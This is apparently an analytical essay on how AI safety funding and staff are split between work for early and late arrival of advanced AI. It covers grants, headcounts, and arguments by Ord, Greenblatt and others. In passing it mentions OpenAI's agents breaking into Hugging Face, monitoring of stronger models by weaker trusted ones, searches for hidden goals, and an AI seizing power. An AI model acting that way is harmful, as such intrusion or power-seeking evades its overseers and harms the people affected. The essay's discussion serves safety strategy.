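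Grantmakers' time may be a better measure than dollars, because Coefficient is short of time rather than money. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. Muehlhauser said that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, it usually delays millions of dollars in grants by another year. He added in the comments that headhunting founders usually takes much more time than answering applications. Dollar totals don't show that a grantmaker who spends three months on one new auditing group might otherwise have reviewed dozens of applications.

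### Stated horizons and career advice

Funders sometimes mention a timeline in their public calls. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from 2025, notes that many AI researchers and developers expect human-level AI "within a decade". Muehlhauser's 2026 post says that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect the full automation of AI research in a year or two. The second timeline is much shorter, but the two texts report different groups' expectations about different milestones.

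A funding announcement can also have a short horizon for reasons other than AI timelines. When EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund, it cited an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether the field's organisations grow large enough in time, and called this a plausible case for committing money early. The urgency comes partly from a wave of new donations that many expect, and small first grants to new organisations could produce benefits long after those 18 months.

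Career advice is harder to count. Ord wants funders, career advisers and movement builders to consider the shape of the whole portfolio, and he thinks the community probably underrates work that takes five or more years to produce results. Recruitment drives instead encourage people to start sooner. Muehlhauser told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. That's a strong reason to apply now instead of starting a PhD, though the offer would be good whatever year AI arrived. McAleese's headcount includes training programmes only as employers. It lists about 20 staff at MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, but they affect the field mainly through the people they train.

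### Eight grants and programmes by earliest payoff

It is easier to tell when the work funded by a particular grant becomes useful than when a whole research area does. Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood's work has already been useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators.

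Longterm Wiki, which copies entries from Coefficient's database, lists smaller sums for theory and training. Its *Alignment Research Center* entry records $1.25 million over two years, from November 2022, for a group known for theoretical work on alignment. Its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* entry records about $1 million in January 2025 for ARENA, a course that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to do alignment research.

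Academics get money through other channels. Cummings (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries through its Alignment Project. Cummings expected a second round in summer 2026, but the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, according to its page *The Alignment Project*. The research group FAR.AI passes on $12 million of Open Philanthropy's money to academics and independent researchers, according to its *Grantmaking* page. One grant funds work to explain the decisions of AI systems that already beat humans at chess and Go.

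Two of Coefficient Giving's own programmes, the Short Timelines team and Project Tailwind, also belong on the list. Coefficient describes Project Tailwind as a search for founders who will build institutions to work on safety problems that nobody is responsible for. The roughly $40 million that Coefficient committed to mathematical safety research over a year, according to one of its grantmakers, belongs there too. The dates below are estimates based on what each grant pays for, not dates given by the funders.

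| Grant or programme | Money | Earliest payoff | Use if AI arrives after 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $36m | 2026, already happened | Some, if the methods carry over to new systems |
| Short Timelines team | Unknown | 2026 or 2027 | Mostly incidental |
| ARENA course | About $1m | 2025 or 2026 | High, since trainees would be in mid-career |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25m | 2023 | High if the theory works |
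| Alignment Project | £27m | 2027 | Varies by project |
| FAR.AI's regranting | $12m | A year or two after each grant | Varies by project |
| Project Tailwind | Unknown | 2027 or 2028 | High if the institutions last |
| Mathematical safety research | About $40m | 2027 | High if it works |

All eight projects could be useful by 2028. Sorting the field by the earliest date each project could help would almost guarantee the conclusion that nearly everything is aimed at early arrival, because that date assumes everything goes well.

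The share of the benefit that comes early is more informative than how soon the first results appear. Someone who finishes ARENA in 2025 and then does research of the same quality every year will have done three years of it if AI arrives in 2028 and fifteen if it arrives in 2040. The course therefore yields five times as much labour if AI arrives at the later date, even though its first results come within a year. By contrast, most of the Short Timelines team's work should lose its value if AI takes until 2040, assuming the team has chosen its projects well.

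The Alignment Research Center grant shows that classifying grants by a group's reputation can mislead. It was general support, which the group could spend on any of its work. At the time, that work included a small team that tested language models for dangerous abilities, though in 2022 someone might reasonably have called the grant basic theory and put it under late arrival. The team examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023 and later became METR. McAleese lists 31 staff at METR and 4 at the Alignment Research Center.

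Grant length isn't much help either in judging whether work is aimed at early arrival. The Alignment Research Center's grant covered two years, but Coefficient renews many of its grants, so successive short grants can fund decades of research. A long grant can also pay for tests of this year's models.

### The same people, counted four ways

Four kinds of work cause most of the difficulty. McAleese's lists include 12 people in basic theory, 30 at two training centres (MATS and the London Initiative for Safe AI), and 45 in Chinese groups, including a research group at Peking University. Another 53 work at five organisations that focus mainly on US policy, among them Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two lists total about 1,110 people.

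One could defend several arrival dates for each of these. Theory is the easiest to classify as work for late arrival, though some theorists hope to finish soon. A training programme produces researchers within months, but senior researchers only after many years. Chinese groups matter more if China catches up with the leading US companies, which is more likely the longer advanced AI takes to arrive. But contacts in Beijing would also be useful in a crisis next year. US policy matters whenever AI arrives, since most of the leading companies are American.

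| Work counted as useful if AI arrives late | People | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Basic theory only | 12 | 1% |
| Theory, training and Chinese groups | 87 | 8% |
| The same, plus US policy | 140 | 13% |
| The same, plus all other governance groups and interpretability | 437 | 39% |

The share ranges from 1% to 39% depending on how the same jobs are counted. In the last row, many people also count towards early arrival, so the shares for different dates would add up to more than 100%. This row is probably closest to how the work functions, because a tool for reading a model's internal states doesn't stop being useful in 2036. It is also the most favourable to the present balance, because it counts in full work that might be obsolete by then. The row includes European regulators too. The European AI Office, with 50 staff, is the largest employer on the non-technical list, and its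 rules could last for decades or look badly out of date in five years.

Critics who cite the 1% and defenders who cite the 39% would be using the same data. They disagree about how much of the work transfers, which a headcount doesn't measure.

### Incentives and research ambition

Some researchers say that the field's incentives discourage work with distant or uncertain rewards. Dan Braun, who works on interpretability, wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* in May 2026 that he wished the median AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He wanted to thank people who had taken such risks without earning much money or recognition, including those whose ideas had failed.

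Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, accepted the point about jobs but not the one about funding. He agreed about jobs because many of them are at AI companies, which push people towards whatever the company needs now. On funding, he was glad that people had tried the Alignment Research Center's approach, but he could not think of an ambitious direction he wanted the field to reward more. He also thought that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a model computes, had been "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because it drew people away from better work.

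Braun replied that he valued some of that interpretability work, along with agent foundations, the theory of deep learning and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. He conceded that all of these get some money, but guessed that Byrnes could earn ten times as much doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company. Braun thinks the funding bias exists because grantmakers struggle to judge proposals without short-term milestones. He later added that most research fields probably have the same problem and that he wasn't claiming AI safety funders could easily fix it.

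The $40 million figure comes from this exchange, in which a Coefficient grantmaker added up the past year's grants to people who were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI, knew the field's literature well and used mathematical methods to get stronger assurances of safety. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives in a year. It is about 10% of Coefficient's public AI safety grants in 2025, or 4% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026, and the true share for the year counted is probably between the two. Both shares are larger than theory's 2% share of technical staff. This counts against a strong form of Braun's claim about funding, though the grantmaker did not say the amount was enough and said Coefficient wanted to spend more.

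None of this shows whether the work assumes early arrival, because a project's ambition is separate from the arrival date it assumes. An ambitious project would achieve a lot if it worked but has a high chance of failing, while a project aimed at early arrival has to produce something soon. In *Returning to ARC*, a researcher who is going back to the Alignment Research Center calls its agenda "an ambitious bet" and plans to push it forward over the next six months. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* looks for technical work ambitious enough to apply to strongly superintelligent systems. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 has more reason to want such work than someone who expects it in 2045.

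Some work for late arrival is unambitious. Adding an AI safety module to a university's computer science degree, for example, is modest and fairly low-risk, and most of the benefit will come after the students graduate. Pragmatic interpretability is modest and quick. It uses simple tools to look for specific problems, such as hidden goals, instead of trying to explain a whole model. Arb estimates that 30 to 60 people work on it.

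The two overlap in practice. If funders and employers favour projects with results in the first year, they will turn away slow projects as well as risky ones. That bias would leave too little work on late arrival even if every grantmaker had a median forecast of 2040 for advanced AI. Moving money to late-arrival projects wouldn't remove the bias, because grantmakers could still choose the most predictable of them.

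Incentives can also affect which future a researcher plans for. *What just happened?* argues that the future could go so many ways that almost any research can seem to matter in one of them, and that a desire for impact or outside pressure then makes it easy to concentrate on the possibilities that suit the researcher best. It reports seeing this especially inside AI companies. The same bias could just as easily affect a theorist who would like twenty more years, so testimony about motives is poor evidence of which way the whole field leans.

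### Data that would settle it

The counts support a modest version of the complaint. The largest funder has reorganised part of its work around early arrival, and very few people do basic theory. But a field with a small theory programme can still be right not to expand it, and counts of current staff don't show how much good one more person would do.

Funders could make a much closer estimate. For each grant, they could rate how useful they expect the work to be if automated AI research arrives in 2028, in 2033 and in 2043. At ten minutes a grant, rating the 226 public grants that Coefficient made in 2025 would take one person about a week. The estimate would also have to include private grants and company safety teams, or it would leave out much of the work. With three ratings, funders wouldn't have to assign a training course or a policy institute to a single year, and readers could see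 how much of each grant's value funders expect to hold up if the arrival date changes.

Seeing the rejected applications would be even more valuable. If Coefficient turns down good proposals for slow work while funding weaker ones that promise results in 2027, its next dollar would be better spent on slow work. If hardly anyone proposes slow work, the shortage is of people and ideas, and changing the funder's priorities wouldn't fix it quickly. Muehlhauser says that many gaps Coefficient considers critical have attracted no good applications. He also says that some organisations could use more money well but fall below its bar for expected returns, and that others are waiting for a grantmaker to have time to evaluate them. Outsiders can't tell how many organisations in either group are doing work that would take ten years.

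## The argument that late-arrival worlds are neglected

Counts of jobs and grants can't show whether work for late arrival deserves more people, so critics of the present balance have had to argue for it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI has a substantial chance of arriving only after ten years or more.
2. Few people in AI safety are planning for that.
3. The first people to work on a scenario do more good than those who join later.
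4. Strong projects exist that would take five years or more to pay off.

If all four hold, and effort doesn't achieve far less when AI arrives late, the next researcher or grant would do more good on a slow project than on another fast one.

Toby Ord is the most prominent person making this case. In *Propose a debate topic*, he suggested the statement that effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines, and called their position "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". When Dylan Richardson replied that their median forecast was fine, Ord answered on 15 January 2026 that people could have the right median and still be "failing to do enough work aimed at the 50% of cases" beyond it. By March, in his Forethought essay, he was less sure that the field was making such a bet, but still thought it was probably underrating work that needs five years or more.

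The 50% figure is easy to misread because it includes arrivals that come after the median but aren't late. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord uses as his example, half the probability lies after 2030 but only 24% lies after January 2037. About half of the cases beyond the median therefore fall in a middle period of six years, and many ordinary projects would finish in time for an arrival in that period.

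Another commenter, EdoArad, wanted the debate to be about the next $100,000 spent on AI safety rather than what the community gets wrong. Ord objected that the mistake is specific to that community, since most citizens and politicians don't neglect late arrival. But EdoArad's question is the better test because it concerns marginal value.

### How likely late arrival is

The argument works even if late arrival isn't the most likely outcome, though Ord's median of 2038 implies a probability of more than half. Some people think late arrival is much more likely than Ord does. Their reasons should be considered separately because the events of 2026 bear on them differently.

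Ege Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. He based it partly on when AI revenue could match the wages of the workers AI would replace, which he put at roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide. Sales at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would reach that level in seven or eight years if they kept growing exponentially. Erdil expected their growth to slow, as the revenue growth of internet companies did after the dotcom boom, and put the chance of full automation within ten years at only about 30%. He also doubted that AI could speed up its own development through better software alone, because researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas. He put the chance of a tenfold acceleration of that kind within the decade at about 10%.

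Evidence since he wrote, in spring 2025, has weakened both points, though not decisively. He thought the whole AI industry was earning in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, but by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at an annual rate of more than $90 billion. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is a software speed-up of the sort he doubted, but it is far short of tenfold.

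Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects AGI later still. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he gave it a 3–10% chance within 10 to 15 years and put his median around 2075, though he called these "butt-numbers". By AGI he means AI that changes the world as humanity has, by working things out and then using what it learns to work out more. He thinks people probably still lack some of the basic ideas about intelligence that this would take. Researchers have to find some of those ideas one after another, so hiring more people hardly helps.

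Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued the other side in Benson-Tilsen and Demski's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). AI companies had already changed their training methods twice in a few years, first to learn from human ratings and then to learn from problems with checkable answers, and he saw no reason they couldn't do so again. They can also keep trying after failures, since a failed capability experiment loses only time and money. And to speed up AI research, AI has to match people only at the skills that matter for it. Demski says his median estimate is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after he talks to Kokotajlo.

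Some of the evidence the two men agreed on in 2025 is now out of date. Demski granted that language models usually made a basic logical error when he asked them to prove a new theorem, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Benson-Tilsen can still defend a claim about inventing concepts. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Views on when AGI comes*, he said he would think AGI was much closer if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and about as often. Ord made the same distinction in July 2026, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He was impressed that AI had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, but he thinks it is harder to invent a new branch of mathematics, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

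Opinion on timelines has also changed too quickly for its state at any one moment to be a reliable guide. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video on why many experts had moved their dates later, but opinion reversed before he published it. By August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the arrival of an Automated Coder ended in April 2030, which leaves no more than a 10% probability for all later dates.

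But his forecast assumes that nobody slows development on purpose, and planners can't assume that. Suppose someone gives late arrival a 10% chance on technical grounds and also sees a 20% chance of a political delay that would push any earlier date back by a decade. Late arrival then has a 28% chance (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), most of it from politics. In this modest form, the premise still holds after the news of 2026. The example also suggests that work for late arrival should include plans for a world where people deliberately held AI back, which would be quite different from one where the technology turned out to be hard.

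### Whether anyone is planning for it

The premise that few people plan for late arrival has the weakest evidence. The same headcount puts such work at 1% to 39% of the field, depending on which jobs one counts. The critics therefore rely on testimony and on an argument about how funders choose what to support.

Benson-Tilsen argues that funders who don't coordinate can neglect useful projects even when their forecasts are correct. Suppose ten funders share a correct forecast and can each afford five projects. If each funds the best five on the same list without checking what the others are funding, all the money goes to those five and the sixth gets nothing. A project that would help in thirty years but not in ten could be sixth on everyone's list, and so go unfunded even though every funder had picked good projects.

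He thinks the gap then sustains itself. People don't expect to get funding for slow projects, so they don't develop them. Funders see few good ones and don't mind, since they expect AGI soon. If he's right, a shortage of applications for slow work is poor evidence that there is nothing worth funding.

The first half of this fits AI safety less well than it would fit a field with many equal funders. Coefficient Giving made roughly 70% of the field's grants by value in 2025, so its staff are very likely to notice when their own grants start to have diminishing returns. With a funder that size, the greater danger is that one team misjudges slow work and nobody else can make up for it.

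Benson-Tilsen says that "pretty nearly everyone isn't interested" when he proposes plans lasting decades, and that their stated reason is the arrival of AGI within a decade. He also has the impression that many people who used to work on such plans recently moved to ones lasting three to ten years. This is one person's testimony, and one of his main proposals is to raise human intelligence, which people may reject for other reasons.

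There is also testimony against this argument. A commenter on Ord's essay had seen almost no research on problems other than alignment that asked how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Research that doesn't ask this assumes late arrival by default, though nobody labels it that way. Some older research may also count as work on late arrival, even if researchers chose it with an early date in mind. Ord's Forethought essay cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who pointed out that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years, which is about what people now call long.

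The critics are probably right that projects that would take decades are neglected, but they have made a much weaker case about the period 10 to 15 years from now.

### Whether the first efforts do the most good

Diminishing returns are the usual reason to favour neglected problems, but a scenario can be neglected because capable people looked at it and found little to do.

Some of the slow work Ord recommends also doesn't behave this way at the start. He wants people to found research fields and build movements, and the first two members of a new field may achieve almost nothing. They have no journal whose reviewers understand their papers and no jobs to offer their students. If a field needs about ten researchers to sustain itself, a grant that pays for ten could do far more than five times as much good as one that pays for two. A funder who accepts the neglect argument and responds with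 a few small grants might then take money from fast projects without giving any slow project enough to sustain itself.

In serial research, each step has to wait for the one before, so a handful of good people may do nearly as well as a hundred. The returns to adding people therefore start high and then drop steeply. For this kind of work, the neglect argument supports starting several small teams and keeping them going for a long time, but not moving a large share of the field. Erdil's forecast matters most for serial research. Someone who reposted his case pointed out that if he is right, many more serial research programmes have time to finish, such as the attempt to show that different minds tend to settle on the same concepts. The long-run stability of the American economy would also matter more than people in AI safety usually assume.

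### Projects that take five years or more

The slow projects Ord lists are mostly ordinary: doing a PhD, writing a book, starting an organisation, or building a career that leads to a senior government job. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* he adds international treaties, alternatives to today's alignment methods, and institutions for a world with little work left for people to do. He would also take European plans to build advanced AI more seriously, because they could be the most important project of all if it takes ten years to arrive, even though they are pointless if it takes two.

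Ord's best example of why time helps comes from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bomber fleets, but each had to be sure that the other had done it. Eventually somebody thought of sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord complains that many people who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question. The example also shows that governments have to be ready to accept an idea, since neither side would at first have agreed to destroy planes it had already built.

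Benson-Tilsen makes a bolder claim for raising human intelligence. He argues that if alignment is too hard for people as they are but not for people with enhanced minds, producing those people a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. His argument depends heavily on that condition being true, and even by his forecast the technology would have to work within a few decades. A reader, Roman Leventov, replied with a longer list of projects for that timescale, from better methods of collective decision-making to brain-computer interfaces, though he warned that AI could use such interfaces to manipulate people.

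Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how much value these projects lose if AI might arrive first. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including time to plan it, find a publisher, and wait a year or more after publication for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. If the book would be worthless in that case and unaffected otherwise, it keeps 80% of its expected value.

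More generally, if *q* is the chance that AI arrives before the project produces results, the project's expected value is multiplied by 1 − *q*. It is the better choice only if its results would be more than 1 / (1 − *q*) times as valuable as those of work that produces results immediately.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value a five-year project keeps | How many times better it must be |
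|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |

Ord's forecast fits the first row. Greenblatt's fits the second, since he gave even odds on the full automation of AI research within five years when he commented on Ord's essay. Kokotajlo's August forecast for an Automated Coder falls below the last row. On that forecast, a project that needs until 2031 would keep less than a tenth of its value, so it would have to be more than ten times better to compensate. But the 2031 figure depends heavily on the choice of milestone, because some books and treaties would still be useful after AI could automate coding.

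None of these multiples is absurd. Ord says that a slow project might be 10 or even 100 times better than the alternative, and that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He also thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI arrived in the fourth year of a five-year project, which would be painful but wouldn't show that they had chosen badly.

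### What the discount leaves out

Ord himself points out the most important omission, which is that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be in five years. This makes early direct work more valuable, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The two effects multiply, so if present neglect doubles the value of direct work today, a slow project in the first row has to be 2.5 times better instead of 1.25 times.

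The calculation also assumes that a project delivers all its value on the day it is completed. A PhD student publishes papers along the way and can leave early if AI starts to move fast, so the table may overstate the loss. If an organisation takes five years to build and AI arrives in the sixth, however, the table counts that as a full success even though the organisation gets only a year of use.

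For the same reason, the discount is far steeper for projects that grow by compounding, a kind Ord considers among the best. Giving What We Can, which he founded with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, took 17 years to grow to more than 10,000 members. A similar organisation founded in 2026 would take until 2043, five years after Ord's median for transformative AI. On his forecast, it would have less than an even chance of reaching that size before transformative AI arrives, so it belongs below the second row of the table rather than in the first row with the book.

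Finally, the discount applies only to the slow project, but a fast project can also lose value if AI arrives much later and the models it studied are no longer in use. The discount also doesn't account for any difference in leverage between the scenarios.

### The successes Ord cites

Ord gives two main examples of compounding. One is Giving What We Can, whose members, by his account, have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. The other is AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions should handle advanced AI. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found this field, and Ord didn't know what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

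Both examples are successes, and both were chosen by someone who knew how they had turned out. People have also started organisations that closed and proposed fields that nobody joined, but those don't appear in essays about the value of starting things. Founding things may still be worthwhile, because a few very large successes can outweigh many failures. If one attempt in 20 does 100 times as much good as the immediate alternative and the rest do none, the average attempt still does 5 times as much good as the alternative. If only one in 200 succeeds, the average attempt does half as much. We can't tell from two successes which of these is closer to the truth. A list of every comparable project started between 2009 and 2016, including those that failed, would be much better evidence.

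It's also hard to know what would have happened if Dafoe hadn't started early. Governments would surely still have wanted advice on AI after ChatGPT. His early start meant that trained people were available when they asked, which is valuable, but worth less than the whole field.

The list is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out projects that people gave up for fear of running out of time. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now meets many people working on such risks who say the book inspired them. After it came out, he decided against writing another book for the same reason, and he now thinks he gave that reason too much weight.

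### Slow institutions and fast technology

All of this assumes that slow projects are useful only if AI arrives late. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt this assumption for work on institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and think it will transform society, but they expect the speed of that transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of this case the year before, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in *AI as Normal Technology*, in which "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity.

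Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may soon find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. They think the work should begin with this delay, by asking whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe, while some people conclude from the delay that AI won't change much. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study such bottlenecks. They also call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence against its risks.

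In Ord's calculation, this moves the deadline later. Suppose AI that could transform medicine exists in 2028, but hospitals and regulators take until 2035 to absorb it. A five-year project to reform drug testing that starts now would finish in 2031. That is three years after the technology arrives, but the project would still be useful because it would finish four years before most of the effects. Someone can therefore expect AI very soon and still want more people on slow institutional work.

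Ord similarly suggests that an AI that became superintelligent inside a data centre might at first be like a brilliant new graduate, without the contacts or experience to run a large company. He guesses that it could take six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. The low end of that range would give institutions almost no time to adapt.

Kapoor and his co-authors would have to give up some of this if AI began to improve itself very rapidly. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says that the normal-technology view holds unless that happens. The three authors take the possibility seriously and are testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The three see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's finding of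 a doubling at Anthropic was about well-specified tasks, so the two results are compatible.

Their view also covers only the harms that spread as society adopts AI, such as lost jobs or the misuse of widely available models. An AI system that tried to seize power wouldn't have to wait for institutions such as hospitals to adopt it. Alignment has to work by the time such a system exists, so slow adoption doesn't give researchers more time to solve it.

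## Whether effort achieves more if AI arrives early

The main defence of the field's present balance is that an hour of work or a dollar does more good if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. If the difference is large enough, the field can reasonably put most of its effort into early arrival, even if people in the field think early arrival is less likely than not.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made this argument in a reply to Ord's essay. He agreed with many of Ord's points but thought that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should still focus on early arrival. He argued that scenarios in which AI arrives early are more neglected and riskier, that it is easier to plan for a world in which less has changed, and that people think better about situations that feel close. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to stay fairly useful if AI comes later.

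Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He said that deferring more to other people would widen his distribution and push its median later. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and warned that these guesses were unstable.

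His conclusion holds only if effort does more good when AI arrives early, and how much more depends on what counts as early. Suppose "most people" means three-quarters of the labour, and returns are logarithmic. If early means within five years, Greenblatt gives that scenario a probability of one half, and effort has to do three times as much good there as it does if AI arrives later. If early means within two and a half years, effort has to do nine times as much good.

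In his July interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord agreed that work for early arrival is more concrete, more neglected and aimed at the time when society is least prepared. He rejected only the blanket advice to work on nothing that takes longer than a year or two. He and Greenblatt therefore disagree mostly about how large an advantage work for early arrival has.

Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists reasons to focus on early arrival and reasons to focus on later arrival, and finds those for early arrival a bit stronger. He suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. That date is early 2029 on the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord uses as his example, and around 2033 on Ord's own forecast. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, since people should ideally weigh the effects of their work across every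 possible date.

### Fewer people will have worked on the problem

If AI arrives early, only the people already working on its safety will have had a chance to improve it, while a late arrival gives many others time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt made this point in 2015. If the yearly amount of safety work grows steadily by a fraction *g*, the total done by the end of 2035 is (1 + *g*)⁸ times the total done by the end of 2027. With logarithmic returns, the next unit of effort is therefore worth (1 + *g*)⁸ times as much if AI arrives at the end of 2027 as it is if AI arrives at the end of 2035.

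Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, which gives a factor between 2.1 and 6. McAleese's headcounts for AI safety, about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of 40% a year and a factor of about 15. Even a factor of 2.1 is a substantial advantage for early arrival.

But the factor applies only to work that produces results in time. A grant made this month to an organisation that doesn't exist yet may achieve nothing by the end of 2027, however neglected that scenario is. The calculation also assumes that today's work doesn't affect the field's growth. If work done now attracts more researchers later, it is worth more under late arrival than the calculation implies, which is why Cotton-Barratt's second model favoured late arrival.

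How much safety work achieves also depends on what everyone else is doing. Delaney thinks that governments and the public aren't taking a rapid takeoff in the next few years very seriously, so the few people who are have unusual influence. Forethought expects that, given more time, governments and other philanthropists will notice the danger and spend money on it, which would leave fewer great opportunities for the present community.

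But that attention might not last. In a 2020 LessWrong thread, *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, Kokotajlo asked what should tilt people towards early or late arrival. One answer was that very late arrival could be as neglected as early arrival. After a long slump in AI, people would have stopped thinking about it and might remember safety researchers as failed prophets. The scenarios in the middle would then receive the most work. Another consideration in the thread was that a war or another disaster might ruin everyone's plans before AI arrives, which lowers the value of preparing for late dates a little further.

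### A world that still looks like this one

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the American president and the major companies to be the same as when he wrote, and the technology to be much the same. By 2035 all of that could have changed. Large language models, for example, didn't exist nine years before he wrote.

Greenblatt and Delaney both say that one reason to work on early arrival is that researchers can plan around companies and methods that already exist. Delaney adds that if AI arrives after a deep slump, through some method other than language models, it is less clear what people should do about it now.

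Estimates of how much this matters are scarce and old. Cotton-Barratt's estimate that current work is 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to later arrival was the median of only five answers, which ranged from 0.5 to 3. The lowest answer means that one of his colleagues thought current work was less relevant to early arrival. His early period ran to 2035, which covers most of the dates that people in AI safety now argue about.

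Unpredictability hurts some projects more than others. According to one answer in the 2020 thread, the further ahead people plan, the more they should gather resources that are useful in any future, especially a general understanding of the world. Work on testing one company's models may lose most of its value if the company fails, but people can train new researchers without knowing which company will be ahead in 2040.

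Greenblatt expects people to reason more practically, and with less bias, about situations that feel close. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought that a preference for close and concrete problems might lead the field to work too much on early arrival. He guessed that fear of looking silly was a stronger bias in the other direction, since few people want to spend twenty years preparing for something that will probably seem absurd in retrospect. His colleagues at the time thought later arrival was several times more likely than arrival by 2035. Preparing for 2030 now carries much less risk of ridicule within the field, so the preference for concrete problems may have become the stronger bias.

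### Access to the leading companies

Safety researchers know which companies would probably build advanced AI if it came soon, and some already work there. This was given in the 2020 thread as a reason to focus on early arrival, since a less sympathetic company or a national government might build it later. Forethought argues that the leading companies are more likely to adopt new safety methods while they have close ties to the people developing those methods. The companies may also listen to unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Forethought thinks that by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to lead, and that Western safety researchers would have much less access.

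This argument is good for some people and poor for others. Delaney thinks that staff at the leading companies and people in key government jobs should focus on very early dates, while high-school students should focus on later ones, even if they share a forecast. Many people in the field are young and will have more senior jobs if AI takes longer. He also notes that anyone who expects the Trump administration to ignore calls for AI regulation has a reason to plan for later dates, when somebody else will be in office. If AI arrives early, people working on safety could therefore have good access to companies but poor access to government.

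Access also doesn't guarantee influence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ord's essay argued that employees of AI companies have no power over whether AI goes well, because the companies exist to build it and can't voluntarily slow down. That is probably too strong, since employees can at least refuse to work there. But Ord told Wiblin that he worries about people in AI safety sacrificing their principles to appeal to whichever companies currently lead. If a different company or country takes the lead by 2035, people who made that sacrifice will have done so for influence over a company that is no longer ahead.

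### Working where the danger is, or where success is possible

Greenblatt also thinks early-arrival worlds are riskier, and Forethought agrees that they probably are. Society would have had less time to prepare, and takeoff would probably be faster. A fast takeoff makes it harder to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. The best reason for doubt is that today's models may be unusually safe. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a good grasp of human values, and AI that arrives soon will probably be the same kind. One participant in the 2020 discussion also expected takeoff to be faster if AI came late, because more spare computing power would have built up by then.

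Even if early arrival is riskier, people shouldn't necessarily focus on it. Delaney describes two opposing considerations. The first, which he calls firefighting, is that people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of it to happen when AI arrives unusually soon, so they should work on early arrival. But people who think catastrophe is very likely may expect humanity to survive mainly if it has more time before AI arrives, so they should work on late arrival. Delaney calls this playing to your outs, after the poker term for cards that could still win a player the hand.

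He connects the second idea with the logistic success curve, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In the dialogue, an investor in a company that makes trading drones hopes that a security expert's advice could raise the company's chance of building a secure system from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the company are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still be practically zero. If the company started with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

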